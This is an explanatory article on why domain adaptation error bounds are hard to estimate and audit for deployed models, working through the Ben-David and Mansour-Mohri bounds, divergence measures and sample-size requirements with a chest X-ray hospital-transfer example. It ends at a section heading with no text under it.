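# Why domain adaptation bounds are hard to estimate and audit in deployment

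## What does someone checking a deployed model have to go on?

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies models trained on one body of data and used on another. Ordinary learning theory assumes that both come from the same probability distribution, so a model's error on held-back examples is a good guide to its error in use. The assumption fails when a new user gets a spam filter trained on other people's email, or when a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients. A domain adaptation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the model's error in the new setting, based on its error in the original setting and measures of how far the two settings differ.

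Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known domain adaptation bound, for a setting with plentiful labelled data from the source distribution and few or no labels from the target distribution, where the model will be used. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced a different distance between distributions that works with a wider range of loss functions. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, argue that high-stakes fields such as healthcare would want performance guarantees before accepting a model. They also found that very few of the papers proposing these bounds calculate a bound's value.

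### Errors, classifiers and VC dimension

The labelled training data come from the source distribution, S. The data in deployment come from the target distribution, T, and the person checking the model usually sees only the inputs, without labels. A classifier h gives each input one of two labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its source error, ε_S(h), is the probability that h is wrong on a new example from S, and its target error, ε_T(h), is the same probability for T.

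People can observe only the share of mistakes in a sample, not these probabilities themselves. They have to add a margin to that share to get an upper bound on the probability of a mistake. Suppose a fixed classifier gets 1,000 of 10,000 held-out source examples wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, then puts its source error below 0.113 with 95% confidence.

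That margin is small because the 10,000 examples were not used to choose the classifier. A learner chooses a classifier because it does well on the training examples, so the training error tends to be too low. The usual remedy is to use a margin wide enough to cover every classifier the learner could have returned, which is the hypothesis class H, so a richer class requires a wider margin.

VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures that richness. It is the largest number of points for which every possible pattern of yes and no labels has a classifier in the class that matches it. For example, a model might reduce each X-ray to a single score and flag the image if the score exceeds a cut-off. The hypothesis class is then the set of all cut-offs. Any single image is flagged by some cut-offs and not by others, but no cut-off can flag the lower-scoring of two images without also flagging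 the higher-scoring one, so the VC dimension is 1. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates that the VC dimension is 3 for half-planes, which split a flat surface along a straight line.

The survey also states the standard theorem that turns VC dimension into a margin. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 0.08 for a class of VC dimension 1 and 1.26 for a class of VC dimension 1,000. The second figure rules nothing out, because a probability can't exceed 1. A bound like this, whose upper limit on error is 1 or more, is called vacuous. Applying the formula directly to neural networks gives upper limits far above 1, because for common types of network the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, and a medium-sized image network has several million.

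A bound can also be non-vacuous and still be useless. At a hospital where 1% of images show pneumonia, a classifier that never reports pneumonia has an error of 0.01. The hospital would learn very little from a guarantee that another model's error is below 0.2.

### A chest X-ray classifier changes hospitals

Models moved from one hospital to another are among the best-documented cases. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. They scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on new NIH images and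 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. A model trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on NIH images. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but these included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a modest drop.

Later work makes the pattern look less regular. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested each on the other three. One design trained on Stanford images fell from an AUC of 0.848 to 0.561 on images from a Boston hospital. Another, also trained on Stanford images, rose from 0.816 to 0.880 on images from Spain. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested NIH-trained networks on images from Stanford and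 Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, though the two comparisons cover slightly different sets of findings. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels in Hanoi may explain the rise.

A working system needs a cut-off for flagging images as well as a good ranking. When Chapagai and colleagues kept the cut-offs tuned at NIH and ran the same network at Stanford, the share of true edema (fluid in the lungs) cases it flagged, its sensitivity, fell from 0.424 to 0.008. It still ranked edema images reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.83. Rafferty and Rajan mostly saw the opposite problem, with networks flagging too many images. One of their Stanford-trained networks correctly left unflagged 79% of images without a given finding at Stanford, but 32% in Boston.

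All of these figures required labels from the new hospital. In Hanoi, five radiologists had to agree on the reading of each of 3,000 test images. Someone checking a live system usually has the labelled training data, the model (or at least the ability to run it), and a large and growing collection of deployment images, but few or no labels for them. An outside auditor may need the developer's cooperation even to get access to the training data and the model.

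A small labelled sample is of limited help. With 100 labelled deployment images, the Hoeffding margin is 0.12. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, those images contain one case on average, which is too few to estimate what share of cases the model misses.

The model's own behaviour is a weak substitute for labels. When the networks in the Stanford and Hanoi tests flagged a finding, the distance between the score and the cut-off separated right flags from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.69. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that drove a decision, but Chapagai and colleagues found that adding them to an error detector calibrated at NIH never raised its AUC by more than 0.011.

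Even the source error is uncertain, because it is measured against labels that can be wrong. Software extracted many of the labels in the public collections from written radiology reports, and the two board-certified radiologists who reviewed a sample for Rafferty and Rajan often disagreed with those labels.

### What can differ between source and target

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs x differs between S and T, but the probability of label y given x is the same in both. In the X-ray case, Mount Sinai's patients averaged 63 years of age, compared with 47 at NIH, and most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners used at the bedsides of patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. These differences are all covariate shift if an image with given features has the same probability of pneumonia in either place.

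Label shift is a change in how common each class is when the distribution of images within each class stays the same. For example, pneumonia may be more common at one hospital than at another but look the same in images from both. Zech and colleagues recorded pneumonia in 1.2% of NIH images and 34.2% of Mount Sinai images. A classifier that never reports pneumonia would therefore have a source error of 0.012 at NIH and a target error of 0.342 at Mount Sinai, even though it behaves the same way at both.

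Label shift and covariate shift generally can't both hold. If only the prevalence of pneumonia changes, from 1.2% at NIH to 34.2% at Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia for every image go up by a factor of about 43. An ambiguous image with a 10% chance of pneumonia at NIH would have an 83% chance at Mount Sinai, whereas covariate shift requires the same image to have the same chance at both hospitals.

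The relation between input and label can also change on its own. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility. This was a looser rule than at NIH or in Indiana, so two identical images could carry different labels at different hospitals. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) attributes the trouble with X-ray models to a shift in the labels rather than the images, which covariate shift cannot describe. In practice several of these changes probably happen together, and someone with only unlabelled images cannot detect a new labelling rule.

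Overlap is the separate assumption that every input with positive probability under the deployment distribution T also has positive probability under the training distribution S. Without overlap, some deployment inputs could not have appeared in training, and even perfect knowledge of S does not determine the model's error on them.

Hospital data fit the overlap assumption poorly. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system that an image came from, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The images it assigned to Mount Sinai therefore included nearly all of Mount Sinai's test images and at most about 0.05% of NIH's, which makes such images at least 1,800 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. Overlap in the strict sense might still hold, since 0.05% is not zero, but very little of the training data would then be relevant to deployment.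 When Breitholtz and Johansson wanted an X-ray test that satisfied overlap, they moved a fifth of the NIH collection into a source made of Stanford images, but no such mixing occurs when a model is actually moved between hospitals.

### The form of the bounds, and two standards for them

In the classic bounds, target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the source and target inputs, and the joint error, λ. Someone checking the model can estimate the source error from labelled source data, and the distance from unlabelled images from both hospitals. But they can't estimate λ without target labels, because it is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the hypothesis class achieves. If one hospital counts "possible pneumonia" as a positive and the other does not, no classifier can match both hospitals' labels, and λ is large however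 similar the images are.

Whether such a bound helps the person checking the model depends on two properties, and the bound can have one without the other.

A bound is estimable if someone can calculate a valid upper limit on it from the available data. A limit is valid if it holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the random draw of the samples. Every term in the bound needs an upper limit, because the terms are added together. The calculation must also be feasible. Breitholtz and Johansson treat feasibility as a separate question, but an auditor can't use a term that no computer can finish evaluating, just as they can't use one that requires missing labels.

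A bound is auditable if a second party can check both the calculation and the assumptions behind it. The held-back test from earlier does well by this standard, because an auditor can rerun the model on the 10,000 images, recount the mistakes, and look for records showing that the developer drew those images at random and kept them out of training.

A bound that assumes covariate shift is hard to audit because the auditor can repeat all of the arithmetic but has no statistical test for the assumption, as Breitholtz and Johansson acknowledge of their own bound. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues assumes little beyond independent samples from each distribution, but it contains λ, whose value the auditor cannot determine.

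Many methods offer only an estimate of target error that is right on average. Such an estimate is not a limit, and it can't be put through this kind of check. It will typically fall below the true error in a good share of cases, often about half, and those are the cases a safety limit is meant to cover. Adding a margin can sometimes turn an estimate into a limit. For example, the share of mistakes among 100 labelled deployment images is also only right on average, but Hoeffding's inequality turns it into a limit because the scatter of a random sample is well understood.

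No such margin is available when the average is over deployments. For the NIH-trained network above, a forecast that AUC would stay the same after a move was 0.033 too high at Stanford and 0.064 too low in Hanoi. These errors partly cancel, leaving an average error of under 0.02, but the model still did worse than forecast at Stanford. To add a margin, an auditor would need to know how much such errors vary across hospitals, and that the next hospital resembles a random draw from those already studied. An auditor with only one hospital's unlabelled images can't check either.

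## How do the bounds get from training error to deployment error?

A classifier's error can change between two hospitals because the inputs are different or because the same inputs get different labels. Each change can add only a limited amount to the error, and the classic bounds come from working out how much. Ben-David and colleagues begin with a simple version. They describe the labels in each setting by a function, f_S for the source and f_T for the target, whose value at an input is the probability that the label is positive. Their Theorem 1 holds for every classifier h:

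ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(S, T) + min( E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| )

The last term is the average gap between the two labelling functions, over source inputs (E_S) or target inputs (E_T), whichever average is smaller. It is zero under covariate shift, but nobody can measure it without target labels. The middle term is the L1 divergence, which is twice the total variation distance. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to the same set of inputs, such as all images from portable scanners.

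The proof changes the setting from source to target in two steps. The first step keeps the source inputs but labels them by the target's rule, which raises the error by at most E_S|f_S − f_T|. The second step keeps the target's rule and switches to the target's inputs. The error at each input lies between 0 and 1, so the average error rises by at most the total variation distance. Making the two changes in the opposite order gives the version with E_T.

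The bound in Ben-David and colleagues' Theorem 1 includes the L1 divergence, which is twice the total variation distance, because it adds up the differences in density over all inputs. Only inputs that are more common in the target can raise the error, and these account for exactly half of that sum, so the theorem would still hold with half the L1 divergence.

### An example with cut-offs

Suppose each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and target inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1. The hypothesis class contains a classifier for every cut-off from 0 to 1, and each classifier labels an input positive if it is at or above its cut-off. The correct cut-off is 0.70 for both source and target, and the model's cut-off is 0.75.

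The model is wrong on inputs between 0.70 and 0.75. That range contains 5% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs, so the source error is 0.05 and the target error is 0.10. Someone checking the model without target labels would know only the source error.

The upper half of the range contains half of the source inputs and all of the target inputs. No other event has a larger difference in probability, so the total variation distance is 0.5 and the L1 divergence is 1. Theorem 1 gives an upper limit of 0.05 + 1 + 0 = 1.05, which is vacuous. With half the L1 divergence, the limit would be 0.55.

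### Counting only the differences that affect a classifier

Ben-David and colleagues replace the L1 divergence because it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, a problem the next section covers. They also consider it too strict, because it covers every possible event, including many that could never be the set of inputs that a classifier in the class gets wrong.

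A change to the example illustrates the second reason. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 1,000 equal slivers and target inputs fall only in every other sliver, those slivers hold all of the target inputs and half of the source inputs, so the L1 divergence is still 1. But a model with the wrong cut-off makes its mistakes on an unbroken interval, and no interval differs in probability by more than 0.001 between source and target. The model with a cut-off of 0.75 would therefore have a target error within 0.001 of its source error, while the bound from Theorem 1 would still be 1.05.

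The remedy is to compare S and T only on sets of inputs that the classifiers can mark out. The H-divergence does this for one classifier at a time:

d_H(S, T) = 2 × the largest value, over h in H, of | Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1] |

In the X-ray case, Pr_S[h(x) = 1] is the share of images that h flags at the first hospital, and Pr_T[h(x) = 1] is the share it flags at the second. The H-divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares for any classifier in the class. It requires no labels, and it is never larger than the L1 divergence.

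The largest change in the share of positives for any one cut-off is still not quite the right quantity for a bound on error. The model with a cut-off of 0.75 is wrong on inputs between its own cut-off and the correct one, and a single cut-off cannot mark out such an interval. The difference between source and target can be twice as large for a pair of classifiers as for one. Suppose the target inputs are uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, and the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 as before. The share of positives then changes by at most 0.25 for any one cut-off. But if the correct cut-off is 0.25 and the model's is 0.75, the model is wrong on half of the source inputs and all of the target inputs. Its error rises by 0.5, so a bound that allowed for a rise of only 0.25 would be false.

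Ben-David and colleagues therefore use the symmetric-difference class, HΔH. For every pair of classifiers in H, this class contains the function that equals 1 where the two disagree and 0 where they agree. The HΔH-divergence is the H-divergence of this new class, so it is twice the largest change, from source to target, in how often two classifiers disagree. Writing ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source input, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same probability on a target input, half of the HΔH-divergence is

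disc(S, T) = the largest value, over h and h′ in H, of | ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′) |

This is the discrepancy distance for 0-1 loss, which counts each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0.

The factors of 2 are conventional, but confusing them can make a useful bound vacuous or a valid bound false. A quantity's name does not always show whether it includes the factor. Redko and colleagues, for instance, give "total variation distance" as another name for the doubled quantity. The conventions used here are listed below, with values for the original example, where the target inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.

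| Measure | Sets of inputs | Factor | Largest possible value | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Any | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| L1 divergence | Any | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| H-divergence | Where one classifier gives a positive label | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HΔH-divergence | Where two classifiers disagree | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Discrepancy distance (0-1 loss) | Where two classifiers disagree | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

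Restricting the class to cut-offs does not help in this example, because the cut-offs 0.5 and 1 mark out exactly the event on which S and T differ most. A very rich class has the same problem in general. A *domain classifier* is trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that if such a classifier succeeds easily, the discrepancy is large and the bound is loose. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospital systems succeeded almost every time.

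The discrepancy can be small even without overlap. If the source inputs fell only in the odd-numbered slivers and the target inputs only in the even-numbered ones, no input could occur in both settings. The total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, but the discrepancy for cut-offs would be only 0.002. More generally, Ben-David and colleagues note that regions which occur in only one setting affect their measure only where classifiers disagree.

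### The proof of the main bound

The bound that people usually mean by "the Ben-David bound" is Theorem 2 in the 2010 paper:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + disc(S, T) + λ

The published statement replaces disc(S, T) with the distance between two finite samples and adds a margin for sampling error. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues had stated nearly the same theorem in 2007 in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, describing it as essentially a restatement of the 2006 result with a small correction.

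The proof compares the model with another classifier in the class, g, whose source and target errors add up to the joint error, so ε_S(g) + ε_T(g) = λ. Ben-David and colleagues call g the ideal joint hypothesis. The proof doesn't require knowing which classifier g is.

Start with the target error of h. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either g is wrong on it too, or g is right and so disagrees with h. This is the triangle inequality for classification error, and it gives

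ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(g) + ε_T(h, g)

The labels now matter only through g, since whether h and g disagree on an input has nothing to do with its label.

Next, swap the disagreement on target inputs for the disagreement on source inputs. Both h and g belong to the class, so their rate of disagreement changes by at most the discrepancy distance:

ε_T(h, g) ≤ ε_S(h, g) + disc(S, T)

Finally, return from disagreements to errors. If h and g give different labels to a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so

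ε_S(h, g) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(g)

Putting the three inequalities together gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + disc(S, T) + ε_S(g) + ε_T(g)

The last two terms add up to λ, which completes the proof. The same argument works when labels are partly random, if a classifier's error is defined as the average gap between its answer and the probability of a positive label.

λ enters because the argument goes through g and has to allow for g's mistakes in both settings. Ben-David and colleagues make no assumption about how the two labelling rules are related, so they can't limit the target error in absolute terms, only relative to how well some classifier in the class does in both settings. A large λ therefore makes the bound useless.

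Theorem 2 can give a looser bound than Theorem 1. Suppose both hospitals use the same labelling rule, but 10% of labels at each are wrong at random. The last term of Theorem 1 is then zero because the labelling functions are identical. Every classifier has an error of at least 0.10 at each hospital, so λ is at least 0.20. If the two hospitals' patients were also identical, Theorem 1 would give a bound of 0.10 for the best classifier, which is its exact error, while Theorem 2 would give at least 0.30.

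### Why the bound is so loose for the cut-off model

In the original example, a cut-off of 0.70 classifies every input correctly in both settings, so it is the ideal joint classifier and λ is 0. The source error is 0.05 and the discrepancy distance is 0.5, so Theorem 2 gives an upper limit of 0.55. This limit is not vacuous, but it is more than five times the true target error of 0.10. Theorem 1 gives the same limit if its unnecessary factor of 2 is removed.

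All of the slack comes from the swap. The triangle inequality at the start of the proof holds with equality here, because g makes no mistakes and so the model's target error of 0.10 equals its rate of disagreement with g. The last inequality also holds with equality, with both sides at 0.05. The model's rate of disagreement with g rises by 0.05, from 0.05 on source inputs to 0.10 on target inputs, but the bound allows for a rise of 0.5.

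That figure comes from pairs of classifiers unrelated to the model. Classifiers with cut-offs of 0.5 and 1 disagree on half of the source inputs and all of the target inputs, a difference of 0.5. The first would be wrong on 40% of target inputs and the second on 60%, and no reasonable learner would return either after seeing the source data. Cut-offs of 0 and 0.5 also produce a difference of 0.5, but in the opposite direction, because they disagree on half of the source inputs and none of the target inputs. The definition takes the absolute value, so this pair counts too, although a fall in disagreement from source to target could never make the model worse in deployment.

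The search covers all pairs because one member stands for g, which can't be found without target labels, and the other stands for the model, which could be any classifier the learner might have returned. Theorem 2 has to hold for all of them. An auditor checking a particular model doesn't need so general a guarantee, and localised versions of the discrepancy, covered in a later section, take advantage of this.

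The theorem's bound cannot be tightened for all classifiers at once. With the same inputs, suppose the correct cut-off is 0.5 and the model's cut-off is 1. The source error is then 0.5 and the target error is 1, which equals the bound of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0. However, the bound adds the same 0.5 to the good model's source error as it does to this model's.

The discrepancy distance is also the same whichever setting is the source. If we reverse the example, so that source inputs lie between 0.5 and 1 and target inputs between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is still 0.5. In the original direction, a model's error could at most double, because target inputs were at most twice as concentrated as source inputs in any region. In the reverse direction, a model can be right on every source input and wrong on half of the target inputs. This happens if the correct cut-off is 0 and the model's is 0.5, because the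 two disagree only on inputs that never occurred in training. A hospital would want to distinguish these situations but can't do so from the discrepancy alone.

Reweighting the source data can tighten the bound. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh propose weighting the source examples to make the discrepancy as small as possible. In the original direction, ignoring every source input below 0.5 makes the remaining source inputs match the target. The discrepancy falls to 0 and the weighted source error is 0.10, so the bound equals the true target error of 0.10, leaving aside the margin for finite samples. In the reverse direction, no weights can help because half of the target inputs fall in an interval with no source examples. Mansour and colleagues prove that the discrepancy cannot fall below the share of target inputs in such a region.

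### Other losses and a second bound

Mansour and colleagues also extended the distance beyond yes-or-no labels. Many models predict a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and being wrong by one day is better than being wrong by ten. A loss function L measures the cost of giving one answer when the right answer is another. Write L_S(h, h′) for the average loss between the predictions of h and h′ on source inputs, and L_T(h, h′) for the same average on target inputs. The general discrepancy distance is

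disc_L(S, T) = the largest value, over h and h′ in H, of | L_S(h, h′) − L_T(h, h′) |

With 0-1 loss, the discrepancy distance is the same as the earlier definition. With other losses, it can be zero even when the distributions differ, so it is not always a distance in the strict sense. For example, suppose each predictor multiplies a single number by a constant, and the loss is the squared difference between predictions. If the source input is always 5 and the target input is equally often 1 or 7, the average squared input is 25 for both. Every pair of predictors then has the same average loss on the source and the target, so the discrepancy is zero.

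Their bound, Theorem 8, goes through two classifiers instead of one. Let g_S be the best classifier in the class for the source and g_T the best for the target. For any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality,

L_T(h, f_T) ≤ L_T(g_T, f_T) + L_S(h, g_S) + disc_L(S, T) + L_S(g_S, g_T)

The terms on the right are the smallest target loss that the class allows, the gap L_S(h, g_S) between the model h and the best source classifier g_S, the discrepancy, and the gap between g_S and the best target classifier g_T. When the last two terms are small, the model's loss in deployment can exceed that of the best available classifier by little more than L_S(h, g_S).

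The proof follows the same steps as before. The triangle inequality bounds the target loss of h by L_T(h, g_T) plus the target loss of g_T. L_T(h, g_T) is at most L_S(h, g_T) plus the discrepancy, and by the triangle inequality again, L_S(h, g_T) is at most L_S(h, g_S) plus L_S(g_S, g_T). The proof printed in *Domain Adaptation* takes these steps in a different order and ends with L_T(g_S, g_T), where the stated theorem has L_S(g_S, g_T). Both versions are true. Mohri's later lecture slides, also titled *Domain Adaptation*, include both and use the smaller of the two last terms.

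The triangle inequality restricts which losses the bound covers. Absolute error satisfies it, but squared error does not. For example, the squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared differences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. For squared error and some other losses, Mansour and colleagues compare the model trained on source data with the model that the same algorithm would have produced from labelled target data. They show that, for a family of methods that includes support vector machines, the losses of these two models at any input differ by at most a multiple of the square root of the discrepancy. This result assumes that the target labelling function belongs to the hypothesis class and agrees with the source labels on the training inputs. It can show that missing target labels did little harm, but it does not limit the error on target data, since the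 model trained on target data might also be poor.

### Which bound is smaller?

Mansour and colleagues point out that three terms in the Ben-David bound depend on the correct labels: the model's source error and the two errors of g that make up λ. Only one term in Theorem 8, L_T(g_T, f_T), compares a classifier's answers with the labels directly. The difference matters most when no classifier in the class fits the labels well.

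Their extreme case is a class with one classifier, h. The discrepancy is then zero, because h never disagrees with itself. Theorem 8 gives exactly the target error of h. The Ben-David bound gives the target error plus twice the source error, since λ contains both errors and the source error appears once more by itself. If h is wrong 20% of the time in both settings, Theorem 8 gives 0.20 and the Ben-David bound gives 0.60. If h is wrong 34% of the time, the Ben-David bound is vacuous. The result is at least three times the target error whenever the source error is at least as large as the target error. (The paper prints this condition the wrong way round.)

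A factor of 3 can also arise without such a strange class. In the earlier example with randomly wrong labels, the best classifier had an error of 0.10 and Theorem 2 gave 0.30. Theorem 8 gives 0.10 there, because the model, g_S and g_T are the same classifier and the gaps between them are zero. More generally, when one classifier g is best in both settings, Theorem 8 never gives a larger bound than Theorem 2. Theorem 2 contains ε_S(h) + ε_S(g) where Theorem 8 has only the disagreement ε_S(h, g), which is at most that sum by the triangle inequality.

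The comparison can reverse when the best source and target classifiers differ. In a hypothetical example, three classifiers never misclassify the same image. A is always right at the source hospital but wrong on 40% of images at the target hospital, and B is the reverse. C, the model in use, is wrong on 5% of images at each hospital. A and C disagree on 5% of source images and 45% of target images, so the discrepancy is 0.40.

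C is the ideal joint classifier, so λ is 0.10 and the Ben-David bound is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.55. Theorem 8 uses A and B instead, which disagree on 40% of images at either hospital, so its bound is 0 + 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.85. The Ben-David bound is smaller here, but Mansour and colleagues describe the two bounds as incomparable in general, meaning that either can be smaller.

The bound in Mohri's slides, *Domain Adaptation*, removes this disadvantage by taking the smallest total over all pairs of classifiers in the class, rather than fixing g_S and g_T as the best classifiers for each setting. The best source and target classifiers are one such pair, so the result is never larger than the bound in Theorem 8. Another pair uses the ideal joint classifier for both, which gives ε_S(h, g) + disc(S, T) + ε_T(g). The proof of Theorem 2 reaches this expression just before its last step, so the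 result is never larger than the Ben-David bound either. For A, B and C, it is 0.45.

None of this makes the bounds easier to calculate. An auditor can measure the model's source error directly, but Theorem 8 replaces it with the model's disagreement with g_S, a classifier that someone would first have to find. Choosing the best pair in Mohri's version requires target labels. For the cut-off model, all three bounds give 0.55, because 0.5 of each comes from the same discrepancy distance.

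## How much data does it take to estimate the distance?

Someone checking a model has to use unlabelled inputs sampled from the source and the target to put an upper bound on the distance between the two distributions. A few thousand inputs are enough for some distances, but no number is enough for the total variation distance without assumptions about the distributions.

### Why total variation cannot be estimated

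When data are continuous, the distance between two distributions can't be estimated by calculating the distance between their samples, because no exact value ever comes up twice. If two hospitals had identical patients and each supplied 1,000 X-rays, the set of the first hospital's images would contain all of one sample and none of the other. The estimated distance would be 1, although the true distance is 0. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) notes that this estimate does not converge to the true distance, however large the samples are.

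Inputs with a finite number of values do repeat, but often too rarely to be useful. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow about a billion combinations. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, describe a pair of distributions that shows the difficulty. With a billion combinations, both distributions put half of their probability on the same million common combinations. Each spreads the other half over 250 million rare combinations, and the two rare sets don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 0.5.

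Suppose we draw 100,000 patients from each hospital and count the matches, meaning pairs of patients from different hospitals with the same combination. The common combinations produce about 2,500 matches. If the hospitals were identical, the rare combinations would add about 10 more. But the number of common matches varies by about 50 from one draw to the next, so nobody could tell from the total whether those 10 were missing.

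In general, with n possible values, no algorithm can reliably tell such a pair from two identical distributions unless the number of samples grows at least in proportion to n^(2/3), which is a million here. Batu and colleagues first claimed this in the 2000 version of their paper, the version that Ben-David and colleagues cite. That proof had gaps, and Valiant later proved the result.

Batu and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only slightly more data than this minimum, but it tests for something narrower than an auditor would want to know. With a billion combinations, a version that reliably rejects any pair with a total variation distance above 0.1 is guaranteed to accept a pair only if their distance is below about two in a million, and no two real hospitals are that similar. Estimating the distance itself takes more data. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation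 of the L₁ Distance*, report that the number of samples must be much larger than n/ln n, where n is the number of combinations, or about 48 million here. The obvious method needs a number of samples much larger than n.

Since these requirements grow with n, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, conclude that on an infinite domain, such as the real numbers, a method may need arbitrarily large samples even when the distance is large. Jiao and colleagues quote a more precise result about the error of the best possible classifier between two classes, which is a simple function of the total variation distance. In terms of the distance, for any method and any sample size, there are distributions for which the estimate is off by nearly 0.5 on average. In the worst case, then, no method does much better than ignoring the data and always answering 0.5, which is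 never off by more than 0.5.

Samples can still show that the distance is large. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise hospital systems, and it was almost never wrong, which implies that the total variation distance between NIH and Mount Sinai images is roughly 0.999 or more. But an upper limit on target error requires an upper limit on the distance, and samples alone can't provide a useful one.

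### The margin in the Ben-David bound

The discrepancy distance avoids this problem by considering only regions where two classifiers in the class disagree. For a single pair of classifiers chosen in advance, about 370 images from each hospital are enough to estimate the change in their disagreement rate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence.

The discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs, so the estimate must be accurate for every pair at once. A class of VC dimension d can divide the 2m inputs in two samples of size m in at most about (2m)^d ways, and pairs of classifiers can do so in at most about the square of that number. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of ways, which is 2d·ln(2m). Ben-David and colleagues adapted their margin from a theorem by Kifer and colleagues. For confidence 1 − δ, the term they add in Theorem 2 is

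4 × √( (2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

Their own experiment shows how large this margin can be. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled Amazon reviews for each type of product. They described each review by its counts of 1,600 common words and word pairs, and used linear classifiers, which have a VC dimension of 1,601 with that many features. With 5,500 reviews from each of two product types and 95% confidence, the margin is about 9.3. The discrepancy can't exceed 1, so a margin of 1 or more provides no information. It takes about 727,000 reviews of each type to bring the margin below 1, and about 98 million to bring it down to 0.1.

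The published term is twice as large as it needs to be because Theorem 2 uses half of the HΔH-divergence but adds the margin for the whole divergence. Halving the margin as well reduces it to 4.7 for 5,500 reviews, and a margin of 0.1 then requires about 23 million reviews of each type.

When Ben-David and colleagues compared their theory with the measured errors, they left this term out because the unlabelled samples were large. They also said they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers and only wanted to see whether it had the right shape. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an auditor who drops the term no longer has a valid bound.

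Neural networks require much more data. The necessary sample size grows slightly faster than the VC dimension, and so at least as fast as the number of parameters. For a network with a VC dimension of 5 million, shrinking even the halved margin to 0.1 takes about 100 billion images from each hospital. Zech and colleagues had 158,323 images from three hospital systems.

These figures are for the worst case, so an estimate may be much more accurate than the formula guarantees. But rich classes do cause large errors in practice. Linear classifiers with 1,600 features can usually fit any labeling of 1,601 points. Given 800 reviews from each of two identical distributions, some classifier in the class could probably separate the samples perfectly, which would make the estimated discrepancy 1 when the true discrepancy is 0.

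### Measuring how well a class fits noise

VC dimension depends only on the class of classifiers, but Rademacher complexity, which Mansour and colleagues use, also depends on the data. It is calculated by labeling the sample with coin flips and finding the classifier in the class that most closely matches those labels or their opposites. The complexity is the average closeness of that match over many rounds of flips. On the scale in *Domain Adaptation*, it is near 0 for a class that can't fit noise and about 1 for a class that can fit any pattern.

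Corollary 7 of Mansour and colleagues gives a two-part margin of error for the discrepancy distance. With 5,500 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the first part is 0.12 for any hypothesis class. The second part is four times the sum of the class's complexities on the two samples, though they note that twice the sum is enough.

The second part can be large for neural networks. Large image networks can often memorise randomly labelled training sets, and a class that does so on both samples has a complexity of about 1 on each, which makes the second part about 8, or 4 with the smaller constant.

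Rademacher complexity doesn't help with very simple classes either. For cut-offs on a single number, the whole margin is about 0.26 with the smaller constant, whereas the halved VC margin is 0.13. It helps when a class is rich but the data are simple. If the reviews varied along only ten directions, the 1,600-feature linear classifiers could fit noise no better than classifiers with ten features. Their VC dimension would still be 1,601, but their Rademacher complexity would be lower because the data are simpler. Finding the classifier that best matches the coin flips can be very hard, as can finding the discrepancy, which the next section covers.

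### Other measures of the difference

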